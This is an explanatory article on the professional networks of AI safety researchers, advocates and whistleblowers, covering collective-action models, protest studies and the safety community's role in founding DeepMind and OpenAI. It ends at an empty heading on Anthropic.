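# Coordination networks among AI safety researchers, advocates and whistleblowers

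## The people, the organisations and the ties between them

Coordination networks in AI safety are the professional and personal links through which people worried about advanced artificial intelligence find one another, share information and sometimes act together. These people fear that if companies build AI systems faster than anyone learns to control them, the systems may do grave harm, which some think could extend to human extinction. A community around this concern has been growing since the early 2000s, and since 2022 it has had the attention of newspapers, legislators and very rich donors.

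The links matter because acting on the concern can be risky. An engineer who signs an open letter, resigns in protest or writes to a regulator may lose a job, company shares and their reputation, and may have to pay a lawyer. These expected losses, plus the time spent, are the participation cost. Contacts can lower it, for instance when a colleague agrees to sign as well. They can also spread hype, meaning claims about how powerful AI is or how soon it will arrive that go beyond the evidence, and they can help a new company find staff.

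### Researchers, advocates and whistleblowers

Some safety researchers work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Others work at universities, charities, government institutes or third-party evaluators (outside organisations, such as METR, that test or audit a lab's models or practices). Some of the work is technical, such as alignment, the attempt to make a system's behaviour match what people intend. The rest concerns law, policy and forecasting.

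Advocates campaign from outside the labs for rules or limits on AI, through policy papers or street protests. Whistleblowers are current or former insiders who disclose wrongdoing or danger to a regulator, the press or the public. A few small organisations offer them legal help.

People move between these groups, sometimes against their will. Timnit Gebru comes from the neighbouring field of AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination by systems already in use. She was a researcher at Google when she co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Silva recounts in *Whose Safety?* (2026) that the paper led Google to fire her, though Google said she had resigned. She then founded an independent research institute and became one of the industry's best-known public critics.

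People who move in the other direction, into the labs, often start on that path at university. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe an invented computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the web forums where people debate it, and takes a job at a company that builds large language models. In the evenings, the new employee reads safety papers on the same forums. The researchers say this path is close to a real one.

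Many people do an advocate's work for a few weeks without changing jobs. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense, and in June the company said it would not renew the contract. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, treats such employees, academics, students and campaigners as one community. He attributes its successes to a shared culture and to the scarcity of specialists, who could make demands because the labs were competing for them. Belfield quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, advising researchers to "vote with their feet". This leverage depends on being hard to replace, and Belfield notes that gig workers who label data are in a much weaker position.

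### What the ties carry

A tie is a link between two people or organisations. It is strong if they are in close and frequent contact, and weak otherwise. A formal tie is one that somebody has written down.

Employment provides more than any other formal tie. Employees receive a salary and often shares in the company, and they see models and incidents that outsiders hear about late or never. Employment also constrains them, because they owe the company confidentiality and have something to lose. Grants and fellowships provide money and introductions but make recipients dependent on a funder's good opinion. Coalition members pool their names and staff time, so a small group can put its demand to a minister alongside larger ones. When a lab contracts an evaluator, the evaluator gets access to models and the lab gets an outside judgement it can show to others. The lab can usually withdraw that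 access, which gives the evaluator a reason to stay on good terms.

People use informal ties to share what they hesitate to put in a contract or a work email. On public forums such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, people who may never meet spread arguments and build reputations. People who share a house or office gradually learn who keeps a confidence, and they hear of vacancies before anyone advertises them. Staff of rival labs can compare worries at a private dinner without anyone taking minutes. Encrypted group chats also give some protection because the messages are not stored on the employer's servers, though any member can take a screenshot.

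### A common culture

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues call the field an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They did the research at Princeton, whose centre for technology policy, CITP, lists the other four as Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang. They began in 2022 by asking who does AI safety work. Ahmed told the philosophy podcast Overthink, in the episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, that they approached the question through the FTX Future Fund. The fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, much of it to organisations and individuals in this community. The team then studied the practices that form and spread the community's ideas. In a companion project, they asked people who work on alignment what they do each day and how they can tell whether they are making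 progress.

The study names four mechanisms. Online community-building covers web forums and career advice. Forum users post research that no journal has reviewed, and others quickly build on it, while career advisers persuade readers to apply for jobs. Forecasting puts dates and odds on events people worry about, such as the arrival of human-level AI, which gives others numbers to quote. Research papers put the ideas in technical form. Prize competitions pay newcomers to take up a question the community already cares about. In 2022, for example, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, ran a contest on how to find out what an AI system has actually learned, rather than the answers its trainers would approve. The contest drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to EA Crux Project, a website that compiles figures on the field.

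The recruits already have much in common when they arrive. Most of those Ahmed's team came across had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, though some were philosophers or physicists, and they read the same few books. A second podcast, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, summarises her view that a "spiral of reproduced urgency" sustains the community. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) cites the Princeton study among works that criticise the field as ideologically homogeneous and closed to outsiders.

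Testing the charge would take a survey, because a description of forums and prizes can show how ideas travel but not how alike people's opinions are. Ahmed is also a critic of the field, who told Overthink that established institutions "so quickly fell for this hype". Yet insiders have made some of the same complaints. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a 2024 set of 17 interviews with experts in the field, interviewees listed insularity and a lack of independent thought among the community's mistakes. The interviewees did not all think alike, though. Some rejected assumptions behind the standard story in which an AI system seizes power, and named inequality or the collapse of institutions as the greater danger.

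Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, found that none of ten alignment papers in a pilot sample cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person did the coding, and with so few papers the true share could be as high as 28%. Even that would be low for a field whose members often ask others to trust their warnings of danger. A hundred researchers who learned the same arguments from the same books and forums can easily agree on a letter, but their agreement is weaker evidence than a hundred separate judgements would be.

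### The gap between safety and ethics

The AI safety culture does not extend to AI ethics, although both fields say they want to protect people from AI. Critics on the ethics side argue that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI systems harm today. Critics on the safety side respond that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

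Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched a list of safety or ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove false matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed papers with keywords from only one list as pure safety or pure ethics, and papers with keywords from both as mixed. They found 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed papers (9.5%).

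Roytburg and Miller then linked every pair of co-authors among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Of these links, 83.1% were between authors in the same camp, either safety or ethics. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of all possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 21.5% when they randomly reassigned the labels within the same network.

Roytburg and Miller's claim that the remaining bridges between the safety and ethics camps depend on a handful of people is less secure. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the camps, but the figure is still 86.4% when the labels are shuffled. Most of the effect therefore has little to do with safety and ethics, and comes from a few prolific authors linking the network together, as they do in almost any co-authorship network. Roytburg and Miller also write that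 the bridges decay much faster than chance would predict once the busiest authors are gone, but their numbers don't support this. Without the top 200 authors, the best-connected 5% still lie on 50.8% of the paths, compared with 47.5% with shuffled labels and 18.3% in a randomly rewired network.

The finding about ties within each camp is more reliable, but slightly more than half of those 4,564 authors had keywords of both kinds across their papers, so many of them do not fit neatly into either camp.

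Separate conferences explain only a small part of why safety and ethics researchers write with different colleagues. Silva sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that 97.1% of safety papers and 65.8% of ethics papers appeared at the mainstream machine learning and language conferences. Training may also contribute. In a survey of 93 researchers by Bo and colleagues, those with a technical focus reported less collaboration across disciplines than others did. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that exists to bring safety and ethics together, so researchers with no interest in the other field are probably under-represented.

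People can sign the same letter without a tie as strong as co-authorship. But a lawyer's name or news of a petition will probably spread more slowly between the two camps than within either.

### Size, training and money

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy. The same author estimated 300 and 100 for 2022. By these estimates, technical research doubled in three years and non-technical work grew fivefold.

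These numbers are rough. The author based them on a list of organisations, and someone who appears to be the author admits in a reply under the post that the search had missed some. The list also favours groups that call themselves AI safety organisations. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* cites a much larger estimate from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, "several thousand people", which includes researchers at the major labs and in universities. Lab staff and academics account for most of the difference, and lab staff are the people best placed to blow the whistle.

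Published research has grown faster than headcount. By Silva's count, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of papers accepted at the ten conferences, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%, when they overtook the 1,213 papers on ethics. Growth accelerated between 2023 and 2024, when the yearly count rose from 160 to 580. Silva used a language model to classify titles and abstracts, under a narrow definition that excludes ordinary work on reliability. Even under that definition, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt with keeping control of AI systems, deception by them, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three quarters were about interpretability (the study of how models work internally), attacks on models, or alignment training. A researcher may therefore count towards the field's growth without publishing anything on the catastrophes that advocates warn of.

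Many newcomers enter the field through training programmes. The best known is MATS, which places successful applicants with an established safety researcher for some months. Participants gain a mentor who can write a reference, peers who will soon be spread across labs and non-profits, and often a first publication.

Ahmed told Overthink that the community was small in 2022 but very well funded by a series of philanthropies and individual technology billionaires. Relying on a single large donor is risky. The Future Fund, for example, dissolved when Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt in 2022. A small circle of funders can also unintentionally discourage dissent, since a researcher who offends one has few others to approach.

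Headcounts, author lists and grant records cover only the documented part of the network. They miss an engineer who publishes nothing and belongs to no society, and the chat group where that engineer asks whether anyone else has seen the same test result. Journalists can learn about some of these private circles. The writer Jasmine Sun has spent her time at the parties and conferences of Silicon Valley's AI scene and talks to people off the record, as Qureshi reports in introducing an interview with her. Such reporting can establish that these circles exist and what people say in them, but not how many there are or who belongs to them. If a group sets its messages to delete after a week, later researchers have no records to count.

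## Whether networks make it cheaper to take part: models and field evidence

Even a complete map of these contacts would not show whether they change what people do. An engineer with fifty friends in AI safety may sign a letter because of those friends, or she may have made the friends and signed the letter because she was already worried. Economists and sociologists have worked on this problem for decades, mostly to explain riots and street protests, and some have tested their answers in the field. Their evidence comes from students and city dwellers rather than AI workers.

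### The free-rider problem

The economist Mancur Olson set out the basic difficulty, known as the free-rider problem, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Some goods benefit everybody in a group, including people who did nothing to bring them about. Olson argued that a self-interested member of a large group has little reason to contribute to such a good, because one contribution hardly changes the outcome and the contributor alone gives up the time or money it takes.

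A person compares p × B with C, where B is what the good is worth to them, p is how much their own action raises the chance of getting it, and C is the cost of taking part. Suppose a law that requires outside tests of AI systems is worth $50,000 to an engineer, her signature on a letter raises the chance of the law by a tenth of a percentage point, and signing costs her an expected $2,000 in lost pay. Her expected gain from signing is $50 and her expected loss is $2,000, so she doesn't sign, even though she wants the law. If all her colleagues make the same calculation, nobody signs.

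Olson's remedy was "selective incentives", meaning rewards only for contributors or penalties only for those who hold back. He also thought small groups had an advantage, since each contribution matters more and members notice who is missing. A professional network can provide some of this, because colleagues respect people who sign and remember who promised to sign but didn't.

Concern for others also weakens the problem. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone, and who counts other people's lives as part of B, may act even when p is tiny. But if she expects a thousand others to do the work without her, p is close to zero and she can stay out without feeling guilty.

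A growing network can encourage people to take part by making each participant safer, but it can also discourage them by making each one less necessary. Economists call people's actions strategic complements if expecting more others to act makes people more willing to act, and strategic substitutes if it makes them less willing.

### Thresholds

The best-known model of people encouraging one another is in the sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). It gives each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. In a riot, Granovetter wrote, radicals have low thresholds because they gain a lot from rioting and worry little about arrest, while respectable citizens have high ones. A few "instigators" have a threshold of zero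 and will riot alone.

His central example has 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. One person has now acted, so the person with threshold 1 joins in. That makes two, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and the process continues until all 100 are rioting.

If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and everyone else's stays the same, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody now has a threshold of 1. The two people with a threshold of 2 see only one rioter and don't join, so the riot has one participant instead of 100. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

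The size of a protest is therefore a poor guide to how many people were willing to join it. A letter with one signature could come from a company where dozens of others would have signed if a second person had signed first. Making it easier for one person to take part can also matter a great deal if that person comes early in the sequence, and an employer can stop a letter by frightening that same person.

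Granovetter built the example to be fragile. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added a small amount of randomness to individual behaviour, which made the outcome less sensitive to such changes. If one of the two people with threshold 2 joins on impulse, for instance, the gap closes and the rest follow. Cascades in real groups are probably sturdier than the example suggests, though gaps near the start are still the hardest to close because so few people are available to close them.

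The example also assumes that everyone can see the whole crowd. But staff considering a letter usually know only what a few colleagues think, so it matters who talks to whom.

### Common knowledge

In *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (2000), Michael Chwe studied people who learn only through their ties whether others are willing to take part. He showed that they may need common knowledge that plenty of others are willing, beyond each person knowing it individually. Common knowledge means that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on.

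In an office version of one of his examples, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev would each sign a letter, but only if they were sure of at least three signatures, including their own. Ana and Carla each talk to Ben and Dev but not to each other, and Ben and Dev don't talk to each other either.

Ana knows of three willing people: herself, Ben and Dev. But Ben also needs to be sure of three, and he doesn't talk to Dev. Ana doesn't know whether Carla is willing, so for all she knows, Ben knows of only two willing people, himself and Ana. She can't count on him to sign, so she doesn't sign. The other three are in the same position, so nobody signs the letter, even though all four are willing and each knows of three willing people, counting themselves.

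If Ana, Ben and Carla instead all talk to one another, while Dev talks only to Carla, there are still four ties. The three in the triangle now sign, because each knows that all three are willing and that the other two know it too. Dev has heard only from Carla and does not sign.

A group chat can thus create common knowledge that the same number of private conversations cannot, and a public list of names creates it among everyone who reads the list. But one indiscreet member can expose all the others. Chwe's condition is also strict. People who will act when others will probably join them, without being sure, need less common knowledge than his four colleagues do.

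### Complex contagion

Much of the interest in weak ties comes from another idea of Granovetter's, that acquaintances are often more useful than close friends for hearing news because they move in different circles. Damon Centola and Michael Macy, in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007), showed why this may not hold for risky behaviour. One contact is enough to pass on news, but people may want to see several contacts risk their jobs before they do the same, because that makes the act look safer and more respectable, and the reasons for it more believable. Behaviour that spreads only this way is called a complex contagion.

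In a simple model, people stand in a large ring, each with ties to the two nearest people on each side. Everyone acts once two of their contacts have. If two neighbours act first, the next person along has ties to both and joins. The person after that then has two contacts who have acted and joins too, and so the behaviour spreads around the whole ring.

Replacing some of these local ties with long ones across the ring lets news travel faster, because it can take the shortcuts, but the risky behaviour may slow down or stop. A person at the far end of a shortcut sees only one contact act and does nothing, and someone who lost a local tie may now see one contact act instead of two. A complex contagion needs several ties between two groups to spread from one to the other, which Centola and Macy called a wide bridge.

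Five people on the same research team may sign together while hundreds of forum users who each know one signer do not. For the same reason, the sparse co-authorship that Roytburg and Miller measured between AI safety and AI ethics could matter more for signatures than for news. But members of a dense cluster who rely on the same sources can mobilise as quickly around an exaggeration as around an accurate claim.

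### Safety in numbers

A very simple model illustrates safety in numbers, though nobody has fitted it to data. Suppose an employer can punish at most F of the n people who sign a letter and picks them at random. Each signer's risk is then F/n, provided n is at least F.

If F is 3, each signer's risk is 23% when there are 13 signers, the number on a June 2024 letter by current and former lab staff. With 1,134 signers, the number on a cross-company letter in 2026, the risk is 0.3%. Most of this reduction comes from the first 100 signatures, which bring the risk down to 3%. The next thousand can lower it by less than three percentage points.

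The model also shows where a threshold might come from. Let L be what a signer would lose if punished, and b the largest expected loss she will accept. She signs when her expected loss, F/n × L, is no greater than b, which means when n is at least F × L/b. If F is 3, L is $600,000 in pay and shares, and b is $20,000, she waits for a letter with 90 signatures, including her own. If somebody promised to cover two thirds of her losses, she would sign a letter with 30 signatures.

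All this depends on assumptions that may be wrong:

- The employer can punish only three people however many sign. This is plausible if it needs its specialists, and less so if it plans to cut hundreds of jobs anyway.
- Signers know how many others there will be. The first person to sign a letter that ends up with 1,134 names does not know that.
- Punishment means something scarce and visible, such as dismissal. A manager can withhold interesting projects from a much larger number of people.
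- The employer chooses at random, which is the assumption that matters most.

An employer that wants to prevent the next letter has good reason to look for whoever drafted this one. Suppose three of the signers are the organisers and the employer dismisses only them. Each organiser's risk of dismissal is then 100% whether the letter has 13 signatures or 1,134, and the other signers' risk is zero.

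The result is similar in a less extreme case, where the employer is equally likely to target the organisers or pick signers at random. Growth from 13 signatures to 1,134 then lowers an ordinary signer's risk from 11.5% to 0.13%, but an organiser's risk only from 62% to 50%. Large numbers protect late joiners much better than the people who start, and in Granovetter's model no crowd forms unless someone starts it.

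### Freedom Summer

The classic field study of ties and dangerous activism concerns the American civil rights movement. In the summer of 1964 more than 1,000 volunteers, mostly white students from northern colleges, went to Mississippi to register voters and teach in improvised schools. Within ten days local segregationists had murdered three of them, and dozens more suffered beatings and arrests, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Freedom Summer*, a book by the sociologist Doug McAdam. The review describes most of the volunteers as liberal reformers.

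McAdam compared the applications of 720 people who went to Mississippi with those of 241 who applied but did not go. Both groups had cared enough to apply, so he could rule out the explanation that only the volunteers supported civil rights. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and had stronger and more extensive ties to other participants. In a separate analysis, McAdam examined how the network of organisations around applicants at Berkeley and Wisconsin contributed to recruitment.

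The comparison cannot settle whether the ties caused people to go, because applicants were not randomly assigned their friends. The most committed students probably had the most committed friends, and an application form shows only that a person was willing to go, not how willing.

Even if the ties did cause people to go, they may not have made going any safer. A friend on the same bus offered little protection against armed segregationists, but could make it embarrassing to drop out and so harder to stay at home. Olson would have recognised this as a selective incentive. The difference matters for AI workers because a network that relies on embarrassment can get people to act without reducing the risks they face.

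### A social network and the Russian protests of 2011

To separate the effect of ties from the effect of conviction, researchers need some people to have more ties than others for reasons unrelated to their politics. The early spread of VK, Russia's dominant social network, came close to meeting this condition. Pavel Durov launched VK in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University, and invited students there to apply for accounts. Their friends and relatives back home were then more likely to join, so VK spread earlier in cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in Durov's years, and it was still more widely used there in 2011.

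Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, used this accident to study the protests that broke out across Russia in December 2011 after a fraudulent parliamentary election. They compared 625 cities by the number of students each had sent in Durov's five-year cohort, holding constant the numbers in the cohorts just before and just after. This guards against the possibility that cities that generally send more students to Saint Petersburg also protest more.

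By their estimate, 10% more VK users in a city raised the probability of a protest on the first weekend by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. In the sample, 13.4% of cities had a protest that weekend. In a city of average size, 1,000 additional users meant about 50 additional protesters. In cities that had a demonstration, only 0.4% of the population took part.

Enikolopov and colleagues concluded that VK mainly made it easier for people to coordinate. It had a larger effect in larger cities, where finding and organising fellow protesters is harder. Larger cities had less protest when their users were split between VK and Facebook, although people discussed the fraud widely on both. VK does not seem to have worked by turning people against the government. Cities with more VK users gave more votes to the ruling party and its presidential candidates, and in a survey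 some weeks before the election their residents were less likely to say they were ready to protest.

They also found that the number of users had a strong positive relationship with protest only above a threshold of about 23,000 to 30,000 users, or 23% to 25% of a city's population. Below that, the relationship was not significant. This fits Granovetter's model, but a simpler analysis showing the same pattern did not use the accident of Durov's classmates, so part of the pattern may arise because some cities were more political.

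The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) report in their *Online Corrigendum* that they had used the wrong coordinates for 58 of the 625 cities, which distorted two control variables, the distances to Moscow and to Saint Petersburg. With the correct coordinates, the number of students in Durov's cohort no longer predicted VK use well enough for the original method to work, and the baseline analysis could not rule out any effect size in the range they searched.

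Enikolopov and colleagues attribute this to a technical problem. When measured correctly, the two distances have a correlation of 0.98, so including both makes the estimates unreliable. When they kept only one, the results were close to the originals. They preferred to use driving distances, reasoning that students at the time travelled by road, and they say that all results remain qualitatively unchanged.

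The explanation is reasonable, and cities with more students in Durov's cohort were still more likely to have a protest after the correction, a result that never depended on the repair. But the economists chose the new controls knowing that the old ones had failed, so the direction of the effect is more certain than the figures of 4.6 points and 19%. A simple comparison of cities, without using Durov's classmates, gives only about 0.6 points for 10% more users.

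### Repeated protest in Hong Kong

Taking part in a protest may also create ties that make the next one easier to join. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) tested this with university students in Hong Kong in *Persistent Political Engagement*. They gave randomly selected students an indirect incentive to attend a march against authoritarian rule. They also randomly varied how many students in the same subject and year received the incentive, so that some students attended with many classmates and others with few.

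Students who joined the first march because of the incentive were more likely to attend one a year later, though their political beliefs and preferences had not changed. In the version published in 2021, the later increase appeared only when a large enough share of a student's social network had also received the incentive. This looks like Centola and Macy's wide bridge, with several familiar people doing the same thing at once.

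A person who marches for an incentive may differ from one who marches out of conviction, and students in one city are a narrow sample. Still, random assignment gives the experiment a clear advantage over the Freedom Summer comparison. If the result carries over to AI safety, an open letter could matter for the contacts its signers make as well as for its demands, and counting signatures on the day would not measure those contacts.

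### When a larger turnout keeps people away

An experiment at an earlier march in Hong Kong suggests the opposite. Every 1 July, opponents of the Chinese Communist Party marched through the city. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested whether people become more likely to join when they expect more others to come. A week before the 2016 march, they asked students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology whether they planned to go, and to guess what share of the other students surveyed planned to. The true share was 17%.

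The day before the march, the researchers told a randomly chosen two thirds of the students the true figure. Two weeks afterward, they asked all the students whether they had gone. In all, 1,234 students who had grown up in Hong Kong completed the three surveys.

The same information raised some students' expectations and lowered others', so Cantoni and colleagues analysed the two groups separately. The headcounts in this table follow from the percentages and group sizes they report.

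| Student's first guess | Effect of the true figure on expected turnout | Marched, after hearing the figure | Marched, without hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | Up 4.5 percentage points | 8 of 585 (1.4%) | 10 of 288 (3.5%) |
| Above 17% | Down 9.5 percentage points | 18 of 248 (7.3%) | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |

Students were less likely to march after learning that more people planned to go than they had thought, and more likely after learning that fewer did. Their decisions to march were therefore strategic substitutes, whereas many recent models of protest assume complements.

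Only 37 of the 1,234 students marched, and the drop in attendance among those who had guessed too low is significant only at the 10% level. Students reported their own attendance, although a separate test suggested that they were honest about more sensitive matters, such as support for independence. The result is still hard to dismiss because attendance fell among students who came to expect a larger turnout and rose among those who came to expect a smaller one. If students had merely been following what seemed popular, both effects would have gone the other way.

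Cantoni and colleagues offer three explanations and call their evidence for them suggestive. First, the march needed enough people to impress the government, and a student who thought enough others would go could stay at home, as Olson predicted. More altruistic students were more likely to march, which fits this explanation. Second, students thought the government was more likely to crack down on a larger march. Third, going to a small march is a stronger signal of a person's convictions than going to a large one. Students who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they had expected had friends who were more strongly opposed to the authorities, so they may have had more to gain from being seen there.

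The fear of a crackdown exposes another weakness in the F/n model, which treats retaliation as certain. Suppose the employer retaliates one time in ten against a letter with 13 signatures and every time against a letter with 130, and punishes three people whenever it retaliates. A signer's risk of punishment is 2.3% with either letter, so having ten times as many signatures does not make a signer safer.

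The Russian and Hong Kong findings can both be right. VK gave people practical details and news as well as a sense of who else was going, while Cantoni and colleagues changed only what students believed about turnout. A network may well help people learn where to meet and whom to ask for a lawyer, but also lead some of them to conclude that they aren't needed.

Whether other people's participation makes someone more or less likely to join probably depends on the setting. Cantoni and colleagues expect it to make people less likely to join long-running movements under governments that tolerate small protests, and more likely to join one-off uprisings where a crackdown is certain anyway and a larger crowd spreads the harm. Open letters by AI workers look closer to long-running movements, since there have been several and employers have tolerated many of them. But signing a letter takes much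 less effort than marching, so people save less effort by leaving it to others. They may be more likely to leave whistleblowing to others, because it demands more of them and one good disclosure can make a second seem unnecessary. An engineer who believes that three colleagues have already written to the regulator has a strong excuse not to.

Growth can still increase the total number of people who act, even if a smaller share of members do. If a network grows tenfold while that share falls by half, five times as many people act. But the Hong Kong result shows that growth does not always help. A larger network may add signatures to a letter that is safe to sign without adding any organisers or witnesses.

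### What a test among AI workers would need

A published list of signatures shows how many people acted. To learn whether the network made a difference, researchers would need to know how many people could have signed, how many of them heard about the letter in time, and how many of each person's colleagues had already signed. They would also need the letters that failed. An organiser who gives up after four signatures usually publishes nothing, so a collection of published letters will make mobilisation look easier than it is.

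Researchers would have to measure both the expected and the actual harm to people who take part. Before a letter appears, they could ask staff what they expect to lose by signing and how many other names they would want to see first. Afterwards, they could track the pay, promotions and departures of signers and of similar colleagues who did not sign, for long enough to detect quiet retaliation. They would need to track organisers separately, because three dismissals among them would barely change an average over a thousand signers.

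Stated intentions need to be checked against behaviour. In the Hong Kong survey, 17% of students planned to march and 3% did. Engineers who say they would speak out may be no more likely to follow through.

The hardest part is separating the effect of people's contacts from the effect of their convictions. A researcher could follow Cantoni and colleagues and show the current number of signatures to a random half of the employees invited to sign. Another option is to study training programmes that rank their applicants. Those who just got in and those who just missed out should be about equally worried about AI, but only the first group gains the programme's contacts. Comparing what the two groups sign or disclose over the following years would be better evidence of the effect of contacts than measuring how fast the field is growing.

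Such a study would itself put its participants at risk, because a hostile employer could use a leaked record of who was willing to sign and on what terms. An outside body that the staff trusted would have to hold the data.

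## How safety circles helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Starting a company takes far fewer people than organizing a protest or an open letter. A founder may need only one investor and a dozen colleagues, and a single introduction can lead to either. The founders of DeepMind (now part of Google), OpenAI and Anthropic all drew early money, staff or arguments from people who feared what advanced AI might do. Critics conclude that the safety community helped start a capability race, in which each developer goes faster because it expects its rivals to. Defenders reply that the race was coming anyway, and that careful people should be near the front.

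### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, when few investors took human-level AI seriously. Peter Thiel, an investor who did, was funding an annual conference on the subject, the Singularity Summit. The host was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who did much to spread the idea that AI could destroy humanity. According to an account on LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel at the conference and won his backing.

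Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet Thiel. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, according to a New York Times report cited by Business Insider. Thiel agreed to see the three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million. It was DeepMind's first significant investment and one of Thiel's first outside Silicon Valley.

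Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, so he would probably have tried other investors if Thiel had refused. But Thiel rarely backed companies so far from home, and Hassabis might not have reached him without the conference. The safety circle probably made DeepMind's first year or two easier, though it is less clear whether the company would have failed without that help.

Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who became a major donor to work on AI risk, played a smaller part in DeepMind than some accounts suggest. He has said his fund skipped its first funding round, joined the next two, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

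### OpenAI

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity Tallinn had co-founded, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about the technology's long-term risks. Elon Musk attended and soon afterwards gave the institute $10 million for safety research. The conference brought him closer to the field, but he and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, developed the plan for OpenAI in their correspondence.

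Their emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI and through OpenAI's own posts. *OpenAI email archives* (Habryka, 2024) puts them in order. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If so, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" and guessed that he could hire many of the fifty best researchers. A non-profit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, and the researchers would earn what a successful start-up might pay.

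A month later Altman proposed a governing group of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who was becoming the main funder of work on AI risk. Safety was to be a "first-class requirement". Altman also had a letter asking for regulation of AI developers, but advised holding it back until the new project was under way. Musk agreed to all of this.

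Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped that OpenAI would be a neutral group that collaborated widely, but competition began immediately. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day, 11 December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team. The next day OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000, to $275,000, and asked each of them to promise personally to ignore other offers. By February Musk was writing that OpenAI would hire the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind".

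In January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the court papers, warned Musk that sharing AI research openly could increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, answered in an email to his co-founders that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI. He favoured sharing everything for the time being, partly because it helped recruitment.

The safety circle helped OpenAI's founders more with arguments than with money. Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. But Musk traces the company to a personal quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page, who he thought did not take the danger of AI seriously. One biographer dates that quarrel to 2013, well before the Puerto Rico conference, and Musk was rich enough to act on it without any network.

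### Open Philanthropy's grant

Money from the circle followed in March 2017, when the foundation Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, and a seat on OpenAI's board for its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. He and one other board member would oversee safety and governance, and he planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

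Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organisations that studied risks without building AI. The partnership would let Karnofsky press for alignment research from inside OpenAI. It would also make safety research more respectable, improve careers in the field, and help Open Philanthropy form ties with leading scientists.

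Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Dario's sister Daniela. Karnofsky could have learned a great deal about OpenAI from his housemates that other funders did not know. Living with them also made it harder for him to deny OpenAI funding or to judge it impartially afterwards.

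OpenAI would almost certainly have survived without the grant. Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had other significant sources of money. Altman also asked Musk for twice as much, $20 million a year for three years, according to a message listed by Tech Emails, a site that publishes documents from the lawsuit. The board seat and the approval of a cautious funder were harder to get elsewhere. Open Philanthropy said it would later ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Karnofsky has defended the seat as a way to help with governance at a crucial early stage, while acknowledging that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world.

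### Anthropic

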